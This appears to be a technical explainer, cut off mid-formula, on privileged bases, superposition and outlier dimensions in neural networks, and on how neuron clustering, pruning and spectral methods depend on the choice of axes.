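# Privileged-basis assumptions in neuron clustering, pruning and spectral methods under superposition

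## Neurons, directions and what each simplification method takes for granted

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. In a large model each list holds thousands of numbers, too many for a person to follow, so researchers trying to understand a trained network usually simplify it first. Some group neurons that respond alike and study the groups. Some delete neurons, to find out which ones are necessary for a task or to reduce the compute the model uses. Others compute eigenvectors and keep only the few directions along which the numbers vary most. These are all forms of coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description of a network with a simpler one that keeps what matters for some purpose.

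Researchers who cluster or prune neurons assume that a single neuron is a meaningful unit, while those who use eigenvectors assume that the neurons are no better as coordinates than any rotation of them. Each assumption is right for some layers and wrong for others, and in some networks neither neurons nor eigenvectors are the right units.

### Activation vectors, axes and neurons

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A list of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point in a plane, and lengths and angles work much the same way in both. Each number is the point's coordinate along one axis.

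Most networks contain MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which multiply the incoming vector by a weight matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, then multiply by a second matrix. The usual example of such a function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one coordinate axis of the MLP's hidden activations, taken after the nonlinearity.

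Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a vector whose coordinates are not neurons. This vector is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. Layers read from it and write to it linearly, apart from a normalization step discussed below.

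Researchers hope to find features in these vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". There is good evidence that many features correspond to directions. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". If each feature has a direction, the activation vector is a sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a suitable direction.

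There is less agreement on what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and leaned towards a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

### Why a nonlinearity singles out axes

A rotation is a change of axes that preserves the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them. The term here includes reflections, so it covers any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one for which QᵀQ is the identity. Suppose a layer passes the vector h to a later layer, which multiplies it by the weights W. If h is replaced by Qh and W by WQᵀ, the later layer computes WQᵀQh, which equals Wh. Every coordinate of the activation vector can change while the network's output stays the same. The axes of such a layer are therefore no more meaningful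 than any other directions.

An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. For example, a pair of ReLU neurons maps the inputs (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 1) and (0, 0), so later layers can distinguish them. Rotating both inputs by 45 degrees first gives (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), which ReLU maps to (0, 0) in both cases. Later layers cannot recover the difference, whatever their weights. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from rotated ones. In this example, the ReLU makes the neurons a privileged basis.

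In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which changes of axes before each nonlinearity can be undone by a linear map after it. Any invertible linear change can be undone if there is no nonlinearity, but only reordering can be undone with the logistic sigmoid. ReLU allows both reordering and positive rescaling, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones cancels out. To test this, they altered the weights feeding one layer of a small image classifier, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

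The restriction applies to the nonlinearity's input. After the nonlinearity, an analyst can rotate the recorded activations and undo the rotation in the next weight matrix. An analyst can therefore search an MLP's hidden layer for features along directions that don't line up with single neurons, even though those neurons form a privileged basis.

An architecture that treats the neuron axes specially seems to encourage features to align with them, but does not guarantee it. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, trained pairs of small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, which differed only in the nonlinearity. One network in each pair applied tanh to every coordinate separately, while the other applied it to the length of the whole vector and left the direction unchanged. The two functions are identical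 along the axes and differ only between them. Activations tended to gather into discrete clusters arranged around the axes with the elementwise version, but stayed spread out with the rotation-symmetric one. Bird kept every other part of the networks free of special directions, so the clusters can only come from the nonlinearity. The experiment does not show how strong this effect is in a large transformer, where many other parts also single out axes.

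A transformer's residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, and under certain conditions it can be rotated without changing the model's output. *SliceGPT* (2024), a compression method, relies on a theorem that establishes this for models that use RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard length. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to apply a rotation matrix Q. The first step is to merge RMSNorm's learned per-axis multipliers into the matrices that read from the stream. The second is to multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the other side.

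Two common designs interfere with rotating the stream. LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and so singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and switching to RMSNorm fixes this. The second design normalizes a layer's output with per-axis multipliers before adding it to the stream, and rotation changes what such a model computes.

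Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Privacy from Symmetry*. To let a server run a language model without seeing the user's text, they rotated the residual stream by a secret matrix and had the server compute in the rotated coordinates. This required replacing RMSNorm's separate multipliers with a single common one, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4% after fine-tuning. Inside the same model's MLPs, they could only shuffle the neurons, because any other rotation would have failed to pass through the nonlinearity.

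These points concern only what the architecture permits. Training can still make the axes of the residual stream special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports this effect and tentatively attributes it to the Adam optimizer.

### Mixed neurons with and without superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Two small cases show that polysemanticity alone is not enough evidence that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

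Suppose a layer has two tanh neurons and represents two features, French text and mentions of dogs. If French has the direction (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), each feature has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) for French and (−0.707, 0.707) for dogs. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The two directions are still orthogonal, though, so a dot product with (0.707, 0.707) recovers the strength of French without interference from dogs. The polysemanticity comes only from the choice of axes, and rotating the recorded activations back by 45 degrees removes it.

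For the other case, put three features into two dimensions:

- feature A at (0, 1)
- feature B at (0.866, −0.5)
- feature C at (−0.866, −0.5)

The three feature directions, A, B and C, each have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. This triangle is the running example from here on. No choice of two axes separates the three features. Perpendicular axes can line up with only one feature at a time, and the other two then have nonzero components on both axes. If the axes instead lie along A and B, C has coordinate −1 on each, because its direction is minus the sum of theirs.

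This is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so feature directions overlap. The dot product of any two directions in the triangle is −0.5, so when A is active with strength 1, a readout along B or C picks up a false signal of −0.5, called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total squared overlap of d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, which is 1.5 for three directions in a plane. The triangle's six ordered pairs contribute 0.25 each, so it meets the bound, and no other arrangement of three such directions in a plane has less total squared overlap.

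A nonlinear readout makes the overlap tolerable. If the features never take negative values and only one is active, its readout equals its true strength and the other two readouts are negative. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so recovery is exact at any strength, as Shi and colleagues point out. They also note that when all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, those that are absent from most inputs.

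The triangle's layer is linear, and the network's only nonlinearity comes later, in the readout, so the layer's two coordinates are axes rather than neurons. If the three directions are the columns of a matrix W, the network computes the activation vector h = Wx from the feature strengths x, and then the output ReLU(Wᵀh). Replacing W with QW in both places, where Q is a rotation matrix, rotates the layer without changing the function, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW. The coordinates above are therefore one choice among infinitely many.

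For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions, without mentioning neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover each feature's strength to a stated accuracy. Rotation affects neither condition. At every angle, the triangle meets the overlap condition, while the French and dog features fail it however polysemantic the neurons look.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance during training, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) describes this effect and names it incidental polysemanticity. Random initial weights sometimes make one neuron the best early match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. If 1,000 features were matched to 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron.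 A rotation cannot separate two features that are represented only by the same neuron, because they lie along one line.

These sources cannot be distinguished from a list of the things a neuron responds to alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, describes similar competing explanations, including redundancy caused by training noise such as dropout, and adopts superposition as a working hypothesis. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes in a real trained model. The difference matters when simplifying a network because features that are merely rotated need better axes, while features in superposition need more directions than there are axes.

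### Toy models of superposition

The triangle is an idealized example of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to find out whether superposition arises without anyone designing it. They generated artificial inputs x with n features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the n values into m hidden dimensions (h = Wx) and then reconstructed them, either linearly, as Wᵀh + b, or with a ReLU, as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss was the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by the importance assigned to that feature.

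The linear network always kept the m most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. This is close to keeping the leading principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. The ReLU network did the same when its features were always active, but it stored more of them when they were sparse. In one set of runs, the network had five features and two hidden dimensions, and only the statistics of the data changed. It kept two features when all five were always active. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

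These hidden layers are linear, so like the triangle they have no privileged basis. To get neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, making h = ReLU(Wx). Many features now lined up with single neurons. With ten features and five neurons, the outcome depended on how often each feature was active:

| Chance that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Polysemantic neurons |
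|---|---|---|
| about 50% or more | 5 | 0 |
| about 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 |

Each row describes the best of 1,000 training runs, so a typical run may look messier. The task itself also has a weakness, because a network that only has to reproduce its input doesn't need a nonlinearity in the middle. Training tends to bypass it, for instance by keeping the neurons in the positive range, where ReLU has no effect.

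Elhage and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a task that does require one, computing the absolute value of each feature, using 100 features and 40 neurons, and found the same pattern. Every neuron was clean when features were active 30% of the time, a few were slightly mixed at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. At intermediate levels, the same layer contained both clean and polysemantic neurons, and the clean ones tended to carry the most important features.

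A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron represents, but it does not guarantee a clear answer for every neuron. The residual stream is harder to interpret because it has no neurons of its own and many neurons write to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues noted that by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. They expected the stream to carry information in superposition.

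### What each method takes for granted

One way to expose a method's assumptions is to change the axes in a way that should not matter and check whether the result changes. The table applies this test to five common methods.

| Method | After reordering the neurons or axes | After a rotation | Source of its units or directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering neurons | Same groups | Different groups | The network's own axes |
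| Pruning neurons | Same neurons deleted | Different deletions, different network | The network's own axes |
| Principal components | Same components, entries reordered | Components turn with the rotation | Variance in the data |
| Kernel over data points | No change | No change | None; it holds only similarities between inputs |
| Sparse dictionary | Same directions, entries reordered | Directions turn with the rotation | Sparsity in the data |

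Clustering and pruning depend on the choice of axes because they group or remove individual axes. After a rotation, each coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, and there is no reason to expect the new coordinates to form the same groups or be as dispensable as the old ones. Relying on the axes is defensible in an MLP's hidden layer, where the architecture already distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. In the residual stream, clustering axes requires separate evidence that those axes are meaningful.

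A smaller problem with ReLU neurons is that doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's function, but does double the neuron's activations. A pruning rule that ranks neurons by activation size can therefore produce different rankings for two networks that behave identically. Ranking neurons by ablation, which means fixing each one at zero and measuring the effect on the output, avoids this problem, and so does clustering them by correlation.

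Principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, which records how the coordinates vary together. Rotating the data by Q turns C into QCQᵀ and each eigenvector v into Qv, but leaves the variances unchanged, so the analysis finds the same structure in rotated form. A kernel is a table of similarities between inputs, computed for every pair from dot products or distances. Rotations preserve both, so the table does not change. Yukhimchuk and colleagues list this among the limits of their privacy scheme, since the server still sees every distance between points however the client rotates the data. Godfrey and colleagues note that centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score for comparing two networks, is also invariant to rotation. Because a kernel does not depend on the choice of axes, results computed from it describe the inputs and cannot identify a neuron or a direction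 without further work.

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, usually more numerous than the axes, learned so that a few at a time can rebuild each activation vector. Like principal components, it can be rotated together with the data without changing the reconstruction error or the number of directions in use. But it can separate features that principal components cannot. If the French and dog features from earlier are independent, sparse and equally strong, their variance around the mean is the same in every direction, so principal components cannot locate the 45-degree turn that would separate them. However, since most inputs contain at most one of the two features, most activation vectors fall on two lines, which a method that looks for sparsity can find.

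Spectral methods do not depend on how the activation space is rotated, but they make two other assumptions. First, they assume that the directions worth finding are perpendicular. A covariance matrix always has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, whatever the data, and no such set can match the triangle's three directions. Second, they assume that directions with larger values are more important. Spectral truncation keeps the directions with the largest values and discards the rest, although a later layer may depend heavily on a direction in which activations barely vary.

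Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) tested the second assumption on language models in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. SliceGPT removes the residual-stream directions with the least activation energy (the average squared size of the activations along them). Thrash and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the model's output is to a disturbance in each direction, and removed the directions that scored low on the two measures combined. Removing 30% of the dimensions from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, raised perplexity from 12 to 57 under SliceGPT's rule and to 30 under theirs. Both rules use rotated, perpendicular directions, so the difference in perplexity comes from the ranking alone.

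## Finding out whether a layer's axes are special

An analysis of individual neurons needs to specify which activations it uses, because a transformer block produces several activation vectors and the reasons for treating their axes as special differ. The literature is imprecise about this. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) call the coordinates they study neurons, but they measure the residual stream, which has no neurons in the sense used here.

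### Where the activations come from

| Activations | What in the architecture singles out their axes |
|---|---|
| MLP activations | The elementwise nonlinearity |
| MLP outputs | Nothing, because they use the residual stream's axes |
| Queries and keys inside an attention head | Nothing in the plain design; rotary position encoding ties the axes together in pairs |
| Attention outputs | Nothing, because they use the residual stream's axes |
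| Residual stream | Nothing, if the model uses RMSNorm and the analyst merges its multipliers into the next matrices |

Many recent models use a gated MLP, which applies two matrices to the residual stream, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two elementwise. A neuron here is one coordinate of the product. Elementwise multiplication depends on the axes just as an elementwise nonlinearity does, so these neurons also form a privileged basis.

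MLP outputs are easy to confuse with MLP activations because only one matrix separates them. But that matrix mixes all the neurons and writes the result in the residual stream's coordinates. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, includes this matrix and the one that produces attention outputs among those that must rotate with the stream. The axes of the stream and of both outputs are therefore equally arbitrary as far as the architecture goes. Choosing between MLP activations and MLP outputs also affects the size of the circuits an analyst finds, as a later section describes.

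Attention heads allow similar rotations. A head compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product, which doesn't change if both vectors are rotated together. Rotary position encoding restricts these rotations because it turns fixed pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the position of the token (a word or piece of a word). An analyst can also rotate the value vectors within a head, but can't mix coordinates from different heads, because each head weights the tokens differently.

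The table leaves out the effects of training, so for most of these activations the question needs a measurement.

### The kurtosis test

If a layer's axes are not special, its features should point in arbitrary directions relative to them. Elhage and colleagues used this expectation as a test in their 2023 work on the residual stream.

A standard way to pick a random direction in d dimensions is to draw d independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero, then rescale the list to length 1. This works because a cloud of such points looks the same from every angle. The coordinates of a random direction are therefore a sample from a Gaussian, up to scale. Multiplying Gaussian numbers by constants and adding independent ones both give Gaussian numbers. An activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, so its coordinates should also look like d draws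 from a single Gaussian.

Kurtosis is a convenient check on this, because it measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For an activation vector with coordinates hᵢ and mean μ, with both averages running over the d coordinates,

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (hᵢ − μ)²]²

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compute kurtosis separately for each token at each layer and then average the results. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, or 0 in papers that report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3.

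Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few large values because it uses the fourth power of each coordinate. If 1,280 coordinates are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and one of them is then set to 20, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 74. If a component of length 20 instead points in a random direction, it adds only about 20/√1280, or 0.56, to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis stays near 3. A kurtosis of 74 would be extremely unlikely if the axes were arbitrary, so it is evidence of a privileged basis.

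The obvious control is to rotate the recorded activations by a random matrix and compute the kurtosis again. Elhage and colleagues did this and got almost exactly 3. Repeating it with several rotations shows how much the value varies by chance, which matters in narrow layers. The test is useless in a layer with two coordinates, such as the triangle from the previous section, because the formula gives 1 whatever the axes are.

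A kurtosis of 3 does not show that the axes are arbitrary. If every feature lies exactly along one axis but feature strengths are Gaussian, the coordinates are also Gaussian and the kurtosis is 3, even though the axes are fully meaningful. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. A kurtosis well below 3 is also a sign of special axes. For example, it would be close to 1 if every coordinate were either 1 or −1 with equal probability. A layer with both light-tailed and heavy-tailed axes could therefore have an average kurtosis near 3.

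For MLP activations, high kurtosis means much less. Applying ReLU to Gaussian numbers gives a kurtosis of about 5.4, so even an untrained network with random weights would test positive, and the result only confirms that there is a nonlinearity. Matching axes across separately trained models, which the next section covers, is a better guide to whether training has made use of the neurons.

### Outlier dimensions and the Adam optimizer

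The test came out of a puzzle about the residual stream. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers, a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Nothing in the architecture explains why such large values should line up with single axes.

Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions. They counted an axis as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such axes, and the kurtosis was far above 3. They then worked through the possible causes:

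- **Normalization.** They trained a model whose normalization did not subtract the mean and had one shared scale in place of a multiplier per axis. Its tails were, if anything, heavier.
- **Rounding in the finished model.** With that normalization, rotating the stream should make no difference except through rounding errors. They rotated the weights, and the loss barely moved from its baseline of about 3.02. Different random seeds caused larger changes.
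- **Rounding during training.** They trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation for every read and write, and the other used a different rotation each time. Both learned as well as the original.

The last experiment also suggests that outliers build up when many layers work in the same coordinates. In both models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, but with independent rotations only small tails remained.

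Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, by elimination, but they did not test this with another optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the axes. If the first gradient is (1, 0), Adam's first step is (1, 0) times the learning rate. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.707, 0.707), and Adam's step is (1, 1) times the learning rate, which is 41% longer. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves in proportion to the gradient, so it takes the same step in both sets of axes.

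Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out that Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor depend on the axes, whereas SGD (with or without momentum) does not, nor do Muon and Shampoo, which process a whole gradient matrix at once. Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to differed by 56% in relative size. Adam can therefore affect the axes inside heads as well as those of the residual stream.

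Adam also seems to benefit from the usual axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performed worse when a rotation mixed all of a network's weights, and that the drop was smaller when the rotation stayed within each layer. Elhage and colleagues saw no drop in performance, but their rotations only changed the coordinates in which layers exchange information.

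Swapping the optimizer directly tests whether it causes the outliers. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis climbs above 100 under Adam and stays at about 0 under SGD with momentum. Both versions reach the same loss, though SGD takes about 16 times as many steps. This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model. The result alone doesn't show whether Adam is enough to cause them, or whether other optimizers prevent them in larger models.

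### Other conditions for outliers

Kaul and colleagues made the same comparison in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and added a more precise intervention, an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update and rotates that update back. This keeps Adam's adaptive steps but ties them to different axes. They also tried modifying softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights, so that a head can attend to nothing.

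| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared scale | Modified | 140 |
| RMSProp | One shared scale | Modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared scale | Modified | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared scale | Modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared scale | Modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared scale | Ordinary | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale per axis | Modified | 380.9 |
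| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Modified | 188.4 |

The first five rows are strong evidence that Adam contributes to the high values, especially the fall from 140 to 3.0 when the only change is the axes Adam computes in. But the last three rows show that Adam isn't the only factor, because the high values return with OrthoAdam still in place when the model goes back to the ordinary softmax or to per-axis multipliers.

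Part of the softmax effect comes from the first token of each sequence, which attracts attention from heads that have nothing useful to attend to. In a longer run of the GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax gave a kurtosis of 446 on the first token. On the later tokens it gave 20, compared with 142 for Adam. But in a Llama 2-style model of the same size, the kurtosis on later tokens was about 170 with either optimizer, and it fell to 6.9 only when Kaul and colleagues changed the softmax as well as using OrthoAdam.

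Larger models also need more than a change of optimizer to prevent outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 361.35 with Muon for all parameters. It was 1,575.12 when they used Muon but left the embedding layers to Adam, a common arrangement that trains better. It fell to 0.04 only after they also gave the normalization a single scale and added learned matrices next to the embeddings to spread large values over many axes. The same recipe prevented outliers in a one-trillion-token run.

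Experiments by He and colleagues found outliers with every type of normalization they tried, even one with no learned multipliers. Removing the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced the outliers. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, kurtosis passed 600 with standard normalization and stayed below 10 without it. A smaller learning rate also reduced outliers, as did a larger value of Adam's ε, a constant that makes its steps less adaptive, and SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates it learns during training. Their kurtosis formula first averages each axis over many inputs and has a minimum of 1, so their numbers are not comparable with the baseline of 3.

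*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the role of the optimizer. It proves that, for a small enough step, the main contribution to kurtosis growth under SOAP is no larger than under optimizers that scale each weight separately.

Together, these experiments show that Adam's per-weight scaling is a major cause of outliers, but that it acts together with the normalization and the softmax. A model trained with Adam can have few outliers and one trained with Muon can have many, so knowing the optimizer is no substitute for measuring the activations. This matters in practice because developers no longer use Adam by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with Muon, and *Gram Newton-Schulz*, an article on speeding up Muon, describes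 it as becoming the optimizer of choice for leading language models.

### Dropout and activation functions

Dropout sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training, so it also acts on the axes one at a time. In the toy model from the previous section, which has a linear hidden layer and a ReLU at the output, the angles of the feature directions vary randomly between training runs without dropout. With dropout on the hidden layer and features that are active 20% of the time, the directions avoid the axes at low dropout rates and line up with them at rates above about 50%. The effect is weak or absent when features are active more often.

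Dropout can create a privileged basis where the architecture has none, but it doesn't always push features towards the axes. In a 125-million-parameter language model, He and colleagues found that removing dropout raised their kurtosis measure from 25.6 to 46.7, so dropout was reducing the outliers in that model.

For activation functions, the clearest evidence comes from a different test. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, checks whether activation vectors crowd around a chosen set of directions, which need not be the coordinate axes. The procedure has four steps:

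1. List the directions that might be special, and take the plane through each pair of them.
2. Turn a unit vector through a full circle in that plane.
3. At each angle, record the fraction of activation vectors that lie within a fixed angle of the turning vector, as if counting the points inside a rotating cone of light.
4. Compare the peaks with the positions of the listed directions.

Peaks at the listed directions indicate alignment, while a flat curve indicates none.

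Bird applied this to small autoencoders with activation functions that single out directions other than the neuron axes. In one, the activation function singled out 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. After training, the activations clustered around directions from this set, and Bird found no alignment with the neuron axes. The layer under study had no activation function immediately before it, so the clustering came from training rather than from the function acting directly on the layer's values.

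This test reveals more than kurtosis does because it shows where the activations gather and works for any set of directions. But it is hard to apply to a wide layer. A stream with 1,280 axes has 818,560 pairs of axes, and Bird's cone, with a half-angle of about 26 degrees, would contain almost no activation vectors except those dominated by one or two coordinates.

In large transformers, the activation function affects the size of outliers even though it acts inside the MLP and not on the residual stream. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 2-billion-parameter models with two kinds of gated MLP in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. The largest activation was about 6,000 with SwiGLU, whose gate can grow without limit, and 1,300 with a version whose gate stays between 0 and 1.

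### What a positive test licenses

A high kurtosis shows that some axes differ statistically from random directions, but not that all of them do. In the earlier example, one coordinate out of 1,280 raised the kurtosis to 74, and the other 1,279 were Gaussian draws. A simple follow-up is to recompute the kurtosis without the few largest axes. If it drops to 3, the test gives no reason to cluster or prune the remaining axes as meaningful units.

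The special axes may not represent anything about the input. Qiu and colleagues examined outliers in three families of openly available language models, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, and found that certain axes were large on almost every token, whatever the text. They argue that these axes control the scale of the others. RMSNorm divides all coordinates by their root mean square, so one huge coordinate shrinks the rest. With 1,279 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100, normalization reduces the others to about a third. The learned multipliers then suppress the outlier. In one model, the multiplier for the outlier axis fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed near 1.

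The model still depends on these axes. Training diverged when Qiu and colleagues capped the stream's values at 100. An ablation would therefore show such an axis to be extremely important, but a search for the concept it represents would probably find none. The role is also hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The usual outlier on the first token, in a fixed dimension, reappeared inside that channel.

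Special directions can also lie off the axes, where the kurtosis test cannot find them. In a 2026 essay, Guda measures the residual stream relative to the direction for the model's predicted next token. That direction changes with the prediction, so no fixed set of axes could capture it. Guda treats statistical difference as the minimum requirement for calling a structure privileged and also tests the effect of disturbing it. With the prediction direction set aside, scrambling the highest-variance directions changed the generated text after about one token on average, compared with about 23 tokens for random directions.

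Linking an axis to a concept takes another kind of evidence. Bird points out that even if a whole dataset's activations line up with the axes, this only suggests that single neurons stand for single concepts. To check, an analyst has to sort the inputs into meaningful categories and see whether each category has its own neuron.

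## Comparing a model's own axes with rotated ones

An analyst can measure how well a layer's individual axes match a human concept or another model's axes, then rotate the layer and measure again.

Early comparisons disagreed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units of image classifiers, and those that most strongly activated random directions. They found the images for a random direction as coherent as those for a unit, and concluded that individual units had no special meaning. This is a lenient test, because images with similar activation vectors tend to look alike whatever direction is used to select them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared each unit's response with pixel-level labels for a fixed list of visual concepts, and counted the concepts that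 had a matching unit. A random rotation of a 256-unit layer cut the count by 80%, and smaller rotations cut it by less. The rotated layer held the same information, so the loss came only from the change of axes. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tests.

### The rotation test step by step

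The current version of the test starts with two tables of numbers for the same inputs. The source table X has one column for each axis of the layer. The target table Y has one column for each thing to match, such as an axis of another model, a point in a brain scan or a rating of how pleasant a word is. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses the following procedure, taken from *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which studied vision and hearing.

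1. Split the inputs into training, validation and test sets.
2. For each target column, find the axis of X that correlates with it most strongly on the training inputs. A strong negative correlation also counts.
3. Keep these pairs, compute their correlations on the test inputs and average them. This is the matching score.
4. Rotate X by a random matrix Q and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Do the same for partial rotations. Any rotation consists of turns in a set of perpendicular planes, and the partial rotation Q^α turns each plane by a fraction α of the full angle.
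6. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score, using the training and validation inputs, and score it on the test inputs.

The test inputs must be separate because the best of a thousand axes will correlate with almost anything on the inputs used to choose it.

For example, when the targets are the strengths of the French and dog features from the first section, the score is 1 if each feature has its own axis. After a 45-degree rotation, each axis contains equal parts of both features and the score falls to 0.71.

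| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Own axes score the same as random ones | The axes are arbitrary with respect to this target |
| Own axes score between random and optimized ones | The axes favor the target, but other axes would match it better |
| Own axes score the same as optimized ones | No rotation improves on the axes for this target |
| Own axes score below random ones | The axes avoid the target's directions |

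The meaning of a positive result depends on what the axes are matched against. A match with a labeled property is evidence of what an axis represents, while a match with another model's axes shows only that similar axes recur.

Standardizing the axes before rotating them also matters. If one axis out of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, that axis contributes about ten times as much variance to a typical rotated axis as all the others together. Nearly every rotated axis is then a rough copy of the outlier, and the original axes do better in the comparison for a reason that has little to do with their meaning.

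Another problem is that wide layers score well against everything, because each target has more axes to choose from. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example in which two networks have nothing in common, yet both score 1 against a third, wider network that contains copies of the units of both. Their alternative, soft matching, gives every unit a fixed amount of weight to distribute among its partners. If ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other, the score is

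maximum over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼρᵢⱼ

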